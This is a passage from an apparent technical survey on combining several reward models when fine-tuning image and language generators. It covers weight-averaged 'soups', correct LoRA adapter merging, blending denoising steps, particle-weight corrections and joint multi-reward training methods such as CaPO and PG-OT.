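Models can be tuned on more than one reward before their weights are averaged. For the three-reward case, Rame and colleagues propose training first on all the rewards together, then tuning separate copies of the improved model and averaging them. *Merge and Guide* (2025) similarly trains language models, each on a different mixture of the rewards. It argues that merging these models can come much closer to the best model for a given preference than merging models each tuned on one reward.

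With two rewards, a developer could train models at several weightings and average the two nearest to the user's request. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) does this for language models with

```
share of upper model = ( requested weight - lower weight ) / ( upper weight - lower weight )
```

If two models were trained with reward weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and the user wants 0.4, the model trained at 0.8 gets a share of one third. These models are likely to be closer together than two models tuned on a single reward each, which reduces the error from averaging. But the result is not guaranteed to match a model trained at 0.4, and every extra model needs its own training run.

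### Early adapter mixing: DRaFT and AlignProp

Two methods from 2023 mixed the LoRA adapters of diffusion models tuned on different rewards. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, introduced DRaFT, which backpropagates a reward through the sampling process into the adapter. They tuned one adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on PickScore and another on the human-preference score HPSv2, and generated images with

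```
adapter = a * PickScore adapter + b * HPSv2 adapter
```

The images combined features of both styles and were more saturated and detailed than those of the base model. Clark and colleagues demonstrated control over style by showing images for different values of a and b. They gave no reward scores for the mixtures, so the demonstration did not test the trade-off.

The coefficients a and b don't have to sum to one. If they sum to 0.8, the result is the same as including the unchanged base model in the soup with a coefficient of 0.2. The total therefore controls how far the mixture departs from the base model, and the ratio of a to b controls the balance between the rewards. Clark and colleagues also found that scaling down a single adapter reduced overfitting to its reward better than a KL penalty or stopping training early.

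Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, did report scores. Their method, AlignProp, also backpropagates through sampling, but varies at random how many steps it goes back. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on an aesthetic score and on compressibility, then averaged the two adapters evenly:

| Model | Aesthetics | Compressibility |
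|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic model | 7.13 | 5.57 |
| Even mixture | 6.61 | 7.92 |
| Compressibility model | 5.32 | 8.32 |

Choosing one of the two models at random would average 6.23 on aesthetics and 6.95 on compressibility. The mixture beats both averages, so it satisfies linear mode connectivity at this coefficient. It keeps 71% of the gap on aesthetics and 85% on compressibility, not far from the 75% that the quadratic predicts. This is encouraging for two quite different rewards, but the experiment tested only one coefficient and had no model trained on both rewards for comparison, so it provides little evidence about Pareto optimality.

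### A soup of FLUX.2 models

Researchers have since used soups on much larger generators. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues tuned LoRA adapters for FLUX.2 [dev], a 32-billion-parameter flow model. The first run combined a human-preference reward with checks that the image contained what the prompt asked for and, for strict prompts, nothing else. The second run added detectors for two tricks the first model had learned: inserting garbled text and making illustrations look like photographs. When a detector fired, the image lost any positive preference reward.

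The two models had similar overall results but different weaknesses. On 1,000 test prompts, the first clearly lost to the base model 204 times and the second 234 times, with only 92 prompts in common. Ban and colleagues then averaged the adapters evenly. The table shows how often each model beat the base model according to an AI judge, for two choices of preference reward:

| Model | Trained with Arena's reward model | Trained with PickScore |
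|---|---|---|
| First run | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Second run | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Even soup | 66.0% | 62.6% |
| Soup of two checkpoints from the second run | 64.4% | 56.1% |

The last row is a control, because averaging can improve a model just by smoothing out noise from training. That smoothing explains little of the gain with PickScore. With Arena's reward model, the soup's advantage is small compared with the uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points on each figure. Human voters on Arena, a website where people compare images without knowing which model made them, also rated the soup slightly higher than the first run (1202 against 1190), but the difference is within the margin of error.

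All the results come from a single training seed. The two runs shared most of their rewards, and Ban and colleagues used only equal coefficients. The experiment therefore supports averaging the weights of two similar models to combine their strengths, but it doesn't show that a user could move smoothly between conflicting rewards.

### Averaging LoRA factors by mistake

There is an easy mistake to make when averaging LoRA adapters. Because an adapter changes the network through the product BA, an even soup of two adapters should average the products:

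```
correct update = 1/2 * B_1 A_1  +  1/2 * B_2 A_2
```

It is tempting to average the B matrices and the A matrices separately instead, since they are what the adapter files contain. This gives

```
1/2 (B_1 + B_2) * 1/2 (A_1 + A_2)
    = 1/4 * ( B_1 A_1 + B_2 A_2 + B_1 A_2 + B_2 A_1 )
```

Each adapter's own product now has a quarter of its strength instead of half. The other two terms combine one adapter's B with the other's A, which neither training run produced. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* shows that with unequal coefficients, each adapter's own product is scaled by the square of its intended coefficient. A user who asks for 80% fidelity and 20% aesthetics gets 64% and 4%, plus two cross terms at 16% each.

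The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of factors. Changing the sign of both B and A leaves their product, and so the model, unchanged. But averaging the factors of an adapter with those of its sign-flipped copy gives zero, which removes the tuning. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) warns of the same kind of cancellation between independently trained adapters, and rotates their factors into alignment before averaging them. If the adapters share the same A, averaging the factors gives the correct update, because the average of B_1 and B_2 multiplied by A equals the average of B_1A and B_2A.

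The damage varies in practice. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) found that merging the factors separately typically reduced average performance by more than 10%. *Mostly Reading* (2026) tested adapters that store the contents of documents in a language model, and scaled the factors by the square root of the coefficients. This restores each adapter's own product to its intended strength but keeps the cross terms. The results were mostly similar to the correct average, and where they clearly differed, factor averaging usually did slightly better. The PickScore soup of Ban and colleagues also averaged the factors and still beat both of its parents. A good-looking result therefore doesn't prove that the merge is correct, and the balance between rewards may still be wrong.

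There are two simple ways to get the correct average. The developer can add each adapter's product to the base weights and average the resulting full models. Or they can keep a single adapter by placing the factors side by side:

```
B = [ c_1 B_1   c_2 B_2 ]        A = [ A_1 ]
                                     [ A_2 ]
```

Multiplying these gives c_1 B_1 A_1 + c_2 B_2 A_2, with no cross terms. The rank is the sum of the two original ranks. If the larger adapter is inconvenient, a truncated singular value decomposition gives the closest approximation to the averaged update at the original rank. *Latent Merger* (2026) uses this truncation as a baseline.

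The scale setting can cause another error. LoRA software usually multiplies BA by alpha divided by the rank, where alpha is unrelated to the KL weight of the same name. When Ban and colleagues joined two adapters of rank 64 into one of rank 128, they raised alpha from 128 to 256. Leaving it at 128 would have halved the strength of the whole soup.

### Testing a merge

The most reliable test compares the matrices directly. For a few layers, the developer computes

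```
expected   = c_1 * scale_1 * B_1 A_1  +  c_2 * scale_2 * B_2 A_2
actual     = merged scale * merged B * merged A
difference = largest absolute entry of ( actual - expected )
```

The difference should be no larger than rounding error, and the coefficients should be unequal so that the test also catches swapped adapters. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) merges adapters for a generator that performs visual tasks such as depth estimation. It ran this check on three layers and found a largest difference of about 4 × 10⁻⁹. Saving the merged model at lower precision will increase the difference a little.

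*Open Vision Banana* also merged a single adapter by itself and confirmed that the result reproduced the original scores on 100 images. This check can reveal errors in loading and scaling, but it can't detect factor averaging, because with coefficients of 1 and 0 the squared coefficients are also 1 and 0 and the cross terms vanish. Merging an adapter evenly with an identical copy wouldn't detect it either, since all four terms are then the same and add up to the correct update.

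A better test with images is to merge an adapter, in equal parts, with a copy that has the signs of both factors flipped. A correct merge should reproduce the adapter's images from the same starting noise, apart from rounding differences. If the software averages the factors instead, the images will match the base model's. This test works even when the developer can't inspect the merged matrices.

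### What a soup cannot do

Averaging weights into a soup requires models whose parameters correspond one to one. A developer can't average an adapter for Stable Diffusion with one for FLUX.2, because their layers have different shapes and functions. The arithmetic is possible for two models with the same architecture that were fine-tuned from different base models, but there is little reason to expect linear mode connectivity between them.

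A soup also can't target a reward that no model has been tuned for. If it combines a fidelity model and an aesthetic model, no coefficient controls the number of fingers on a hand. The soup may still help with a related quality. In captioning, Rame and colleagues found that averaging models tuned on two measures could improve other measures too, with the best coefficients depending on how similar each measure was to the training rewards. But this relies on the rewards already overlapping, and a quality that none of the tuned models has learned requires another fine-tuning run.

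## Blending the denoising steps of tuned models

Denoising-step blending uses the same tuned models as a rewarded soup, but it runs all of them at every step and averages their predictions instead of their parameters. Cheng and colleagues call their version Diffusion Blend. The models' parameters don't have to correspond, so models with different architectures can be blended if they work on the same compressed images and the same noise levels. They should also be tuned with the same alpha. If one model were tuned with an alpha of 0.2 and the others with 0.1, its target tilt would be half as large, so its reward would count for about half as much as the user asked.

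### Why the drifts can be averaged

Over a very short denoising step, the sampler moves the image by a definite amount, called the drift, and adds a little fresh noise. The drift per unit of time is

```
drift = (b_t / 2) * x_t  +  b_t * score
```

where b_t is the rate at which the training process adds noise. The first term is the same for every model, so tuning changes the drift only through the score.

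To find that change, suppose we add noise to images from the tilted distribution. Each clean image contributes to the density at x_t just as it does for the base model, except that the tilt multiplies its contribution by exp(r/alpha). Summing over all clean images gives

```
tilted p_t(x_t) = constant * base p_t(x_t) * ( average of exp( r(x_0)/alpha ) given x_t )
```

Taking logarithms and then gradients turns the product into a sum:

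```
tuned drift  = base drift + b_t * control term
control term = gradient of log( average of exp( r(x_0)/alpha ) given x_t )
```

This result is exact, but the control term isn't linear in the reward, so the control term for a weighted sum of rewards isn't the weighted sum of their control terms. Cheng and colleagues therefore swap the average and the exponential. The logarithm then cancels the exponential, which leaves

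```
control term ≈ gradient of ( average of r(x_0) given x_t ) / alpha
```

An average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so this version is linear in the reward. Because the preference weights sum to one, the base drift also comes out right, and

```
drift for the weighted reward ≈ w_1 * drift_1 + ... + w_m * drift_m
```

Gradient guidance makes a similar swap, but blending suffers less from it. The tuned models have learned their own control terms with the exponential still in place (if the fine-tuning worked), so the only error is the difference between the weighted average of the individual swap errors and the swap error of the combined reward. For two rewards and a fairly large alpha, the blended score differs from the exact one by approximately

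```
gradient of  w_1 * w_2 * variance( r_1 - r_2 given x_t ) / ( 2 * alpha^2 )
```

This is zero if the two rewards always differ by the same constant. It is largest when the difference between the rewards varies widely across the images still reachable from x_t, and when that spread changes quickly with x_t.

### The error bound

For a single reward, Cheng and colleagues bound the swap error by L1 * L2 + L3, where

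- L1 is the typical size of the gradient, with respect to x_t, of the part of r/alpha that x_t does not predict;
- L2 is the standard deviation of exp(r/alpha) given x_t, divided by its mean;
- L3 is (1 + 1/alpha) times a measure of how much the distribution of the reward changes shape, beyond merely shifting, when x_t changes.

All three shrink towards the end of denoising, when the noisy image nearly determines the finished one. L1 and L3 are zero if the reward equals some function of x_t plus independent noise.

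A small alpha makes the bound much looser. The two sandwiches from earlier have a gap of 0.18 between their weighted rewards. Suppose both are still equally likely. At an alpha of 1, the exponential of the better one's reward is only 1.2 times the other's, and L2 is 0.09. At an alpha of 0.1, the ratio is 6 and L2 is 0.72. L3 also contains 1/alpha explicitly. Cheng and colleagues accordingly warn that their method might fail if alpha is reduced dramatically. Nobody can compute these quantities for a real image generator, so the bound is more useful for explaining when blending goes wrong than for predicting by how much.

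### A check in one dimension

We can compute the error exactly if an image is a single number x. Let the base distribution be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the rewards be -x²/2 and -9x²/2, which have curvatures 1 and 9. With an alpha of 1, tilting adds each reward's curvature to the inverse variance, so the tuned models produce variances of 1/2 and 1/10. Equal preference weights give a combined curvature of 5 and a target variance of 1/6.

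If we now add noise of variance n, the score of each distribution is a straight line through zero, and its slope (leaving out the minus sign) is one over the total variance:

```
blended slope = 1/2 * ( 1/(1/2 + n) + 1/(1/10 + n) )
exact slope   = 1 / (1/6 + n)
```

| Added noise variance | Blended slope | Exact slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.097 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 0.788 | 0.857 |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 3.75 |
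| 0.01 | 5.53 | 5.66 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 |

The slopes agree at zero noise, where the product of the tuned distributions is exactly the target. At intermediate noise levels, the blended score pulls too weakly towards zero, by 8% at a noise variance of 1 and 11% at 0.1.

The sampler passes through these levels, so the errors affect the finished images even though the last score is right. With many small random steps, the final variance is log(10/2)/(10 - 2), or 0.201, which is 21% above the target of 0.167. The excess is 2% with an alpha of 10 and 35% with an alpha of 0.1. If both rewards were straight lines instead of parabolas, each would only shift the mean and blending would be exact.

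### Drawing one adapter per step

Cheng and colleagues also propose a faster variant. At each step, the sampler draws one LoRA adapter at random, with probabilities equal to the preference weights, and runs only that one.

Choosing an adapter at random at each step approaches the same result as averaging as the steps get shorter. Suppose that denoising takes one unit of time, divided into N steps, and that two adapters' drifts differ by d throughout. The expected movement in each step is the blended one. The random choice adds a variance of w_1 * w_2 * d²/N² per step, or w_1 * w_2 * d²/N over the whole run, while the total variance of the sampler's own noise does not depend on N. As N grows, the effect of the random choice therefore vanishes and only the average drift remains. Cheng and colleagues prove that in the continuous limit the two processes have the same distribution at every noise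 level.

Drawing a model at each denoising step lets every image follow all the rewards in turn, whereas drawing one model per image would give a mixture of images that each follow a single reward.

Real samplers, however, take a limited number of steps. With 50 steps and a weight of 0.1, an adapter runs in 5 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 2, and about one image in 200 never uses it. The timing of those steps also matters, because early steps influence the layout more. The actual balance therefore varies from image to image, most noticeably for rewards with small weights. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the outputs still looked similar to those of full blending.

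### Multiplying Gaussian steps

The method of Zhang and colleagues, Multi-objective Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment (MSDDA), treats each tuned model's step as a Gaussian distribution over the next image, with mean m_i and variance v_i. It raises each distribution to the power of its preference weight and multiplies them. The product is again Gaussian:

```
1/v = w_1/v_1 + ... + w_m/v_m
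m   = v * ( w_1 * m_1/v_1 + ... + w_m * m_m/v_m )
```

Precision is the inverse of variance, so m is a precision-weighted average of the means. MSDDA's step differs from Diffusion Blend's only when the models use different amounts of noise, because equal precisions cancel out of the average.

In that case, the precisions also change the balance between the rewards. Zhang and colleagues ran their VILA model with a sampler noise setting of 1.0 and their ImageReward model with 0.8. If the setting multiplies the standard deviation, as it does in the widely used DDIM sampler, the variances have a ratio of 1 to 0.64. Equal weights then produce a mean that is 61% from the ImageReward model and 39% from the VILA model. The weights keep their ordinary meaning if all the models use the same noise setting.

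### The claim of no approximation error

Zhang and colleagues prove that their product is exact and present this as an advantage over Diffusion Blend. The two samplers are identical when the variances are equal, so the difference in exactness must come from the distribution each is meant to sample.

Let Q(z) be the average reward of the finished images if the base model continues from a candidate next image z. The step-level objective of MSDDA asks each denoising step to

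```
maximise over p:   average of Q(z) under p  -  alpha * KL( p || base step )
```

(Zhang and colleagues also subtract the average reward expected from the current image, but this doesn't affect the solution.) The same algebra as for the tilted distribution gives the optimum:

```
step-level optimum     proportional to   base step(z) * exp( Q(z)/alpha )
```

The proof is correct for this objective. Q is an average, so it is linear in the reward. Raising the optimal step for each reward to the power of that reward's weight and multiplying the results therefore gives the optimal step for the weighted reward.

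But a sampler for the tilted distribution of finished images needs a different step:

```
step for tilted images   proportional to   base step(z) * ( average of exp( r(x_0)/alpha ) given z )
```

The step-level objective takes the average inside the exponential, which is the same swap that Diffusion Blend makes. In Diffusion Blend the swap is an approximation in the combination rule, while in MSDDA it is part of the definition of the target. The one-dimensional example shows how far apart the results can be:

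| Generator, equal weights and alpha = 1 | Final variance |
|---|---|
| Tilted distribution for the weighted reward | 0.167 |
| Blend of two models tuned to their own tilted distributions | 0.201 |
| Blend of two models tuned to the step-level objective | 0.100 |
| Single model tuned to the step-level objective for the weighted reward | 0.100 |

The last two rows agree, as the theorem requires. But both have 40% less variance than the tilted distribution, a larger error than the blend in the second row has. Like reward-gradient guidance, the step-level objective produces less variety than the tilted distribution.

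The theorem also assumes that every optimal step is Gaussian. Multiplying a Gaussian by exp(Q/alpha) gives another Gaussian only if Q is linear or quadratic in z (and not too strongly convex). The assumption is mild for short steps, because Q changes little over the range of a single step.

The experiments don't test the exactness result. Zhang and colleagues derive a way to train for the step-level objective from pairs of preferred and rejected images, but tuned their experimental models with DPOK, a standard reinforcement-learning method that rewards finished images and sums the KL penalties over the steps. Their results are evidence that multiplying the steps of ordinary tuned models works well, which is arguably more useful to a developer who already has such models.

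### Changing the strength of the tilt

The same arithmetic can change the KL weight after training. For finished images, the identity is exact:

```
tilted distribution with alpha/lambda   proportional to   p_base(x)^(1 - lambda) * p_tuned(x)^lambda
```

Cheng and colleagues blend the drifts as (1 - lambda) * base drift + lambda * tuned drift. A lambda of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 0.5 doubles the effective alpha. A lambda above 1 extrapolates to a stronger tilt than the tuned model has. Randomly picking one model at each step can't replace the average in that case, because the base model would need a negative probability.

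*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to the Gaussian steps, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their sampler matches this procedure. *DeRaDiff* describes the step-by-step version as an approximation to the identity for finished images.

In the one-dimensional example, the model tuned on the first reward has a variance of 1/2. With a lambda of 0.5, the target variance is 0.667 and the sampler reaches 0.693, so interpolation tilts the distribution slightly too little. With a lambda of 2, the target is 0.333 and the sampler reaches 0.292, so extrapolation tilts it too much. With a lambda of 3, the variance is 22% too small.

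Manujith and colleagues warn that extrapolation can make the combined variance negative. This can happen only if the two models' variances differ. With a lambda of 2, for example, it happens when the tuned model's step has more than twice the variance of the base model's. If the variances are equal, as their main theorem assumes, the combined variance is the same for every lambda, and any damage must come from pushing the mean too far. The images in *DeRaDiff* deteriorate at high lambda in ways that resemble reward hacking. But Cheng and colleagues found that moderate extrapolation, with lambda above 1, sometimes corrected an object's colour that a retrained model had got wrong.

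Interpolation can also correct an over-tuned model. Manujith and colleagues took three SDXL models with different degrees of reward hacking and blended each with the base model to imitate a healthy one. They used FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images, to measure the distance from the healthy model's images. FID fell from 73 to 51 for the model with the most reward hacking, but only from 50 to 48 for the one with the least. All three ended between 47 and 51, which may be close to the lowest FID possible with 1,000 images per model.

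With several rewards, both controls fit into one formula. If all the variances are equal, the combined mean is

```
mean = base mean + lambda_1 * (mean_1 - base mean) + ... + lambda_m * (mean_m - base mean)
```

The ratios between the lambdas set the balance of the rewards, and the sum of the lambdas, S, sets the strength, giving an effective KL weight of alpha/S. Manujith and colleagues start from this general case, but their derivation drops the base model's factor near the end, so their final formulas are correct only when S is 1. Any other strength requires keeping the base model in the average, with a coefficient of 1 - S.

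### Correcting the blend with particle weights

All of these methods follow a weighted average of the tuned models' scores. At every noise level, that average is the exact score of the product of the models' noisy distributions, each raised to the power of its weight. At zero noise, this product is the target distribution. A sampler that follows these scores still doesn't reproduce the target, which is why the example above ends with a variance of 0.201 instead of the target's 0.167.

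Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, correct the discrepancy with weighted particles. The particles move exactly as they would under blending, but after each step the sampler also updates their weights. For two models, the update is

```
change in log-weight = -( b_t * step length / 2 ) * w_1 * w_2 * || score_1 - score_2 ||^2
```

Particles lose weight where the models' scores differ, and resampling replaces them with copies of the others. In the one-dimensional example, the difference grows with the distance from zero, so the update removes the excess variance, leaving exactly 1/6 in the limit of many particles and short steps. When one coefficient is negative, as in extrapolation, the update changes sign and particles gain weight where the scores differ. The update uses only scores that the sampler has already computed, so it needs no reward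 model.

Mattar and Freedman (2026), in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, extend the idea to almost any positive function of the models' densities. The function could be a sum, which gives a mixture, or a ratio such as p_1/(1 + 100 * p_2), which favours images that are likely under the first model and unlikely under the second. The method works like this:

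1. The developer chooses a starting function that gives the common noise distribution, and a gradual path from it to the target function.
2. Each model moves an equal share of the particles along its own denoising path.
3. The sampler tracks the log-density of every particle under every model.
4. It updates each particle's log-weight by the part of the change along the chosen path that the particle's motion doesn't account for.
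5. At chosen times, it resamples the particles according to their weights.

The third step needs a new formula, because a particle that moves with one model's velocity v must also be evaluated under another model j, whose velocity is v_j:

```
rate of change of log p_j = -divergence of v_j  -  (v_j - v) · score_j
```

The divergence measures how fast model j's flow spreads particles apart, lowering the density. The second term accounts for the particle moving with v instead of v_j, and is zero when v = v_j.

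For a weighted sum of rewards, most of this machinery is unnecessary. If the starting and target functions are both the weighted product and the particles follow the averaged velocity, the densities and divergences cancel, and the general rule reduces to

```
change in log-weight = -( b_t * step length / 2 ) * sum over i of  w_i * || score_i - average score ||^2
```

With two models, this is the formula of Skreta and colleagues. The general method is useful for other rules, or for adding a reward on which nobody has tuned a model. To add such a reward, the sampler also tilts the particle weights by the reward, which it estimates by running each particle to the end of denoising.

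Mattar and Freedman tested this on small models of handwritten digits, one trained on 1s and 6s and the other on 1s and 7s. The ratio above gave the highest weights to 6s, which only the first model had been trained on. The sum of the densities favoured the shared digit, 1. When they added a strong reward for images that look like an upside-down 9, 6s dominated again.

The main obstacle is that a few particles can end up with nearly all the weight. The squared difference between scores adds up over every dimension of an image, so small differences between scores can produce huge differences in weight. In the digit experiments, log-weights differed by thousands even though the images had only 784 pixels. Mattar and Freedman leave this problem open. Skreta and colleagues had the same problem when they applied the correction to ordinary prompt guidance on SDXL, which extrapolates from a model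 without the prompt to one with it. Even large batches collapsed into nearly identical images. Weakening the weights and resampling only during part of the run helped, but 1,024 particles still gave only about 16 distinct images per prompt. In a test with eight prompts, those images followed the prompts better than uncorrected ones.

Their experiment closest to reward blending is on molecules that should bind to two proteins. When they averaged the two models' scores equally, the correction barely changed the average product of the two binding scores, which was 64.1 with it and 64.3 without it (higher is better). The correction helped more when they squared the product of the two distributions to sharpen it, raising the result from 68.1 to 75.5 but somewhat reducing diversity. The theory assumes that every model supplies the exact score of a noisy distribution, which reinforcement learning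 does not guarantee. Neither paper tested the correction on image models tuned for different rewards, so plain blending remains the more practical choice for now.

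## Training one model on several rewards

Rewarded soups and denoising-step blending both start with a separate model tuned for each reward. A developer can instead train a single model on all the rewards at once. The simplest version, fixed-weight training, optimizes one weighted sum of the rewards.

Other methods are usually compared with fixed-weight training, as in the tests of Diffusion Blend, because it directly optimizes the objective that they approximate. A perfectly trained model would score at least as high on that objective as any other model, but real training is imperfect, so a soup sometimes scores higher. The main drawback of fixed-weight training is that each set of reward weights needs its own run, so covering the earlier grid of 66 weightings for three rewards would take 66 runs.

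Changing the weights can also have surprisingly little effect. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP, the human-preference scores HP and HPS, and a fourth reward called ICT. The table shows how often some of the tuned models beat the base model on HP and HPS:

| Weights (ICT:HP:CLIP:HPS) | Wins on HP | Wins on HPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1:1:1 | 52% | 83% |
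| 4:4:1:1 | 57% | 80% |
| HP only | 90% | 57% |
| HPS only | 42% | 88% |

Giving HP four times the weight of HPS barely changed the result, probably because HP could still add less to the sum than HPS. Tuning on HPS alone raised the average HPS score by 0.0138, while tuning on HP alone raised HP by only 0.0022, or 0.0088 when multiplied by four.

### Learning from non-dominated images

Several methods avoid tuning the reward weights and look for one well-balanced model. *Parrot* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses four rewards, for aesthetics, human preference, text match and positive emotion. For each prompt, it generates a batch of images, scores them on every reward, and learns only from the images that no other image in the batch dominates. At the same time, it trains a second network to add detail to short prompts. Parrot outperformed several baselines on various quality measures and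 in a user study.

Parrot also offers some control after training. During training, it generates a separate batch of images for each reward, with a marker for that reward at the start of the prompt, and uses the batch to raise that reward. Users normally include all the markers in their prompts, but they can leave some out to shift the emphasis. Four rewards give 15 possible combinations of markers, but users can't request a specific weighting such as 70:30.

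Discarding dominated images removes clear failures but doesn't resolve conflicts between rewards. The most attractive image in a batch is kept however badly it matches the prompt. The filter also removes fewer images as the number of rewards grows, because one image is then less likely to dominate another.

*Flow-Multi* (Lee and Choi, 2026) applies this filter to groups of four images with four rewards. If the rewards were independent, 3.4 of the four images would survive on average. Flow-Multi then adds each survivor's rewards with equal weights, so it is still a form of fixed-weight training. It standardises these sums across all prompts together, so an image can count as good just because its prompt is easy.

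One of Flow-Multi's rewards comes from GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. On GenEval prompts kept out of training, Flow-Multi scored 0.87, up from 0.70 for the base model. Flow-GRPO, the method that Flow-Multi extends, scored 0.72 when Lee and Choi (2025) ran it. However, the original Flow-GRPO paper reported 0.92, as Lee and Choi note in the version they submitted to the journal, so the comparison is weak evidence for the filter.

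The other measures hardly changed. The aesthetic score rose from 5.80 to 5.86, while PickScore, also a training reward, fell from 22.32 to 22.23. UnifiedReward, a preference measure not used in training, fell from 3.02 to 2.95. Flow-Multi therefore improved one reward a lot with little loss on the others, which is useful, but it did not raise all four.

*POCA* treats the non-dominated images in each group as good examples and the images that dominate no others as bad ones, and ignores the rest. The motivation was a check of 100 training samples, in which the rewards conflicted for 50. POCA starts from AnyText, a generator for pictures that contain writing, and uses rewards for text accuracy, prompt match and human preference. It also sorts the prompts by how accurately the current model writes the requested text, and moves gradually from easy prompts to harder ones.

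On English prompts, the rate of correctly written text rose from 70.4% for the base model to 72.5% with an equally weighted sum, 73.8% with the Pareto selection alone, and 76.5% when the prompts were also ordered. About two thirds of POCA's advantage over the weighted sum came from ordering the prompts. POCA's HPS preference score was slightly lower than the weighted sum's (0.2694 against 0.2708).

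### CaPO's frontier-based pairs

Lee and colleagues developed the win-rate calibration described earlier for CaPO, which trains on pairs of images. The base model makes 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts. For each prompt, CaPO picks the better image of a pair from the non-dominated images and the worse image from those that dominate no others. Images in both sets can't serve as the better one.

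Training then compares how well the tuned network and the base network denoise each image. The more the tuned network reduces the error, the higher the image's implicit reward. CaPO and two earlier objectives, DPO and IPO, all work with the gap between the implicit rewards of the two images:

```
DPO:   minimise  -log sigmoid( beta * gap )
IPO:   minimise  ( 1 - beta * gap )^2
CaPO:  minimise  ( difference in average calibrated reward - beta * gap )^2
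```

DPO keeps widening the gap for every pair, and IPO targets the same gap however much the images differ. CaPO targets a gap that matches the difference in calibrated reward.

This makes CaPO less sensitive to poorly chosen pairs. Suppose that four images have calibrated rewards of (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.5). The first and third are non-dominated, and the second and fourth dominate nothing. If CaPO pairs the first image, as the preferred one, with the fourth, the preferred image has the lower average reward, 0.5 against 0.55. DPO would still train the model to prefer the first image. CaPO's target is the difference between the averages, -0.05, which slightly favours the fourth. Pair selection therefore doesn't replace equal weighting, because the training target still depends on it.

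Lee and colleagues trained SDXL this way on MPS (overall human preference), VQAScore (prompt match) and VILA (aesthetics). The trained model beat the base model 61.2% of the time on MPS, 54.6% on VQAScore and 79.2% on VILA. CaPO models tuned on a single reward had win rates of 61.1%, 53.2% and 83.1% on their respective rewards. Joint training did no worse than single-reward training on the first two rewards and 3.9 points worse on aesthetics.

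### Joint training compared with merging

Lee and colleagues also compared three ways of using the three rewards. The first adds the calibrated rewards and pairs the images with the highest and lowest totals ("sum" in the table). The second merges three single-reward models ("soup"), and the third is joint training on the frontier-based pairs ("frontier"). All three give the rewards equal weight. The table shows average scores for two base models, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3-M):

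| Objective | Method | SDXL: MPS | VQAScore | VILA | SD3-M: MPS | VQAScore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Base model | 11.30 | 0.826 | 5.953 | 13.39 | 0.908 | 5.793 |
| DPO | Sum | 11.48 | 0.829 | 6.193 | 13.50 | 0.910 | 5.832 |
| DPO | Soup | 11.46 | 0.830 | 6.227 | 13.39 | 0.908 | 5.875 |
| DPO | Frontier | 11.54 | 0.834 | 6.294 | 13.55 | 0.909 | 5.922 |
| IPO | Sum | 11.49 | 0.828 | 6.111 | 13.47 | 0.912 | 5.847 |
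| IPO | Soup | 11.44 | 0.830 | 6.154 | 13.39 | 0.910 | 5.848 |
| IPO | Frontier | 11.52 | 0.830 | 6.238 | 13.55 | 0.913 | 5.913 |
| CaPO | Sum | 11.62 | 0.834 | 6.258 | 13.56 | 0.912 | 5.833 |
| CaPO | Soup | 11.44 | 0.835 | 6.259 | 13.60 | 0.911 | 5.896 |
| CaPO | Frontier | 11.66 | 0.839 | 6.340 | 13.58 | 0.914 | 5.943 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that merging performs about as well as frontier-based training under DPO and IPO but worse under CaPO. The MPS scores for SDXL support this, with the merged model trailing by 0.08 under DPO and IPO and by 0.22 under CaPO. For SD3-M the pattern is reversed, as the merged DPO and IPO models have the same average MPS as the base model, while the merged CaPO model has the highest MPS of all.

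The frontier-based pairs beat the soup more consistently on the other two rewards. Their VILA score is higher in all six comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.08, and their VQAScore is always at least as high. The soup has a higher VILA score than the plain sum in all six cases, but a lower MPS in five. Joint training therefore has a small advantage over the soup if the pairs are well chosen, and no clear advantage otherwise. The experiment covers only equal weights, so it doesn't show which method is better with unequal ones.

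### Separate targets for each prompt

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* argues that a single target for all prompts encourages reward hacking, because the best attainable score varies from prompt to prompt. Its method, PG-OT, sets a separate target for each prompt:

1. Before training, the base model makes 50 images for each prompt, and PG-OT keeps the reward scores of the non-dominated ones.
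2. During training, PG-OT matches the scores of new, dominated images to these targets. It uses optimal transport, which looks for the matching with the smallest total squared distance.
3. It follows the reward gradients to move each image's scores towards its targets.
4. A vision-language model looks for early signs of reward hacking. If it finds any, PG-OT drops the reward responsible and goes back to an earlier checkpoint.
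5. Training continues on the remaining rewards, with new targets from the best images that the current model produces.

PG-OT therefore deals with conflict between rewards partly by removing some of them. It ended up with ICT and HP, which pick the image people prefer about 88% of the time, and dropped HPS (73%) and CLIP (60%).

PG-OT reached a joint domination rate of 48% on ICT and HP, compared with 30% for the best fixed weighting and 27% for the best soup. Tuning on HP alone reached 36%, so a fixed sum of rewards did worse than one good reward. Ten annotators preferred PG-OT to a fixed weighting of 2:3:2:3 in 80% of comparisons, to an equal soup in 74%, and to the HP-only model in 61%. Preparing the targets took about 12% of the training time.

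PG-OT beat the base model on CLIP only 44% of the time, so it is a poor choice for a user who wants a higher CLIP score. A soup of only the ICT and HP adapters beat the base model on HPS 83% of the time, although the two models it came from did so only 49% and 57% of the time. Averaging would have to help a great deal to produce this gain, so there is some reason to doubt the soup figures.

### ParetoSlider: the weights as an input

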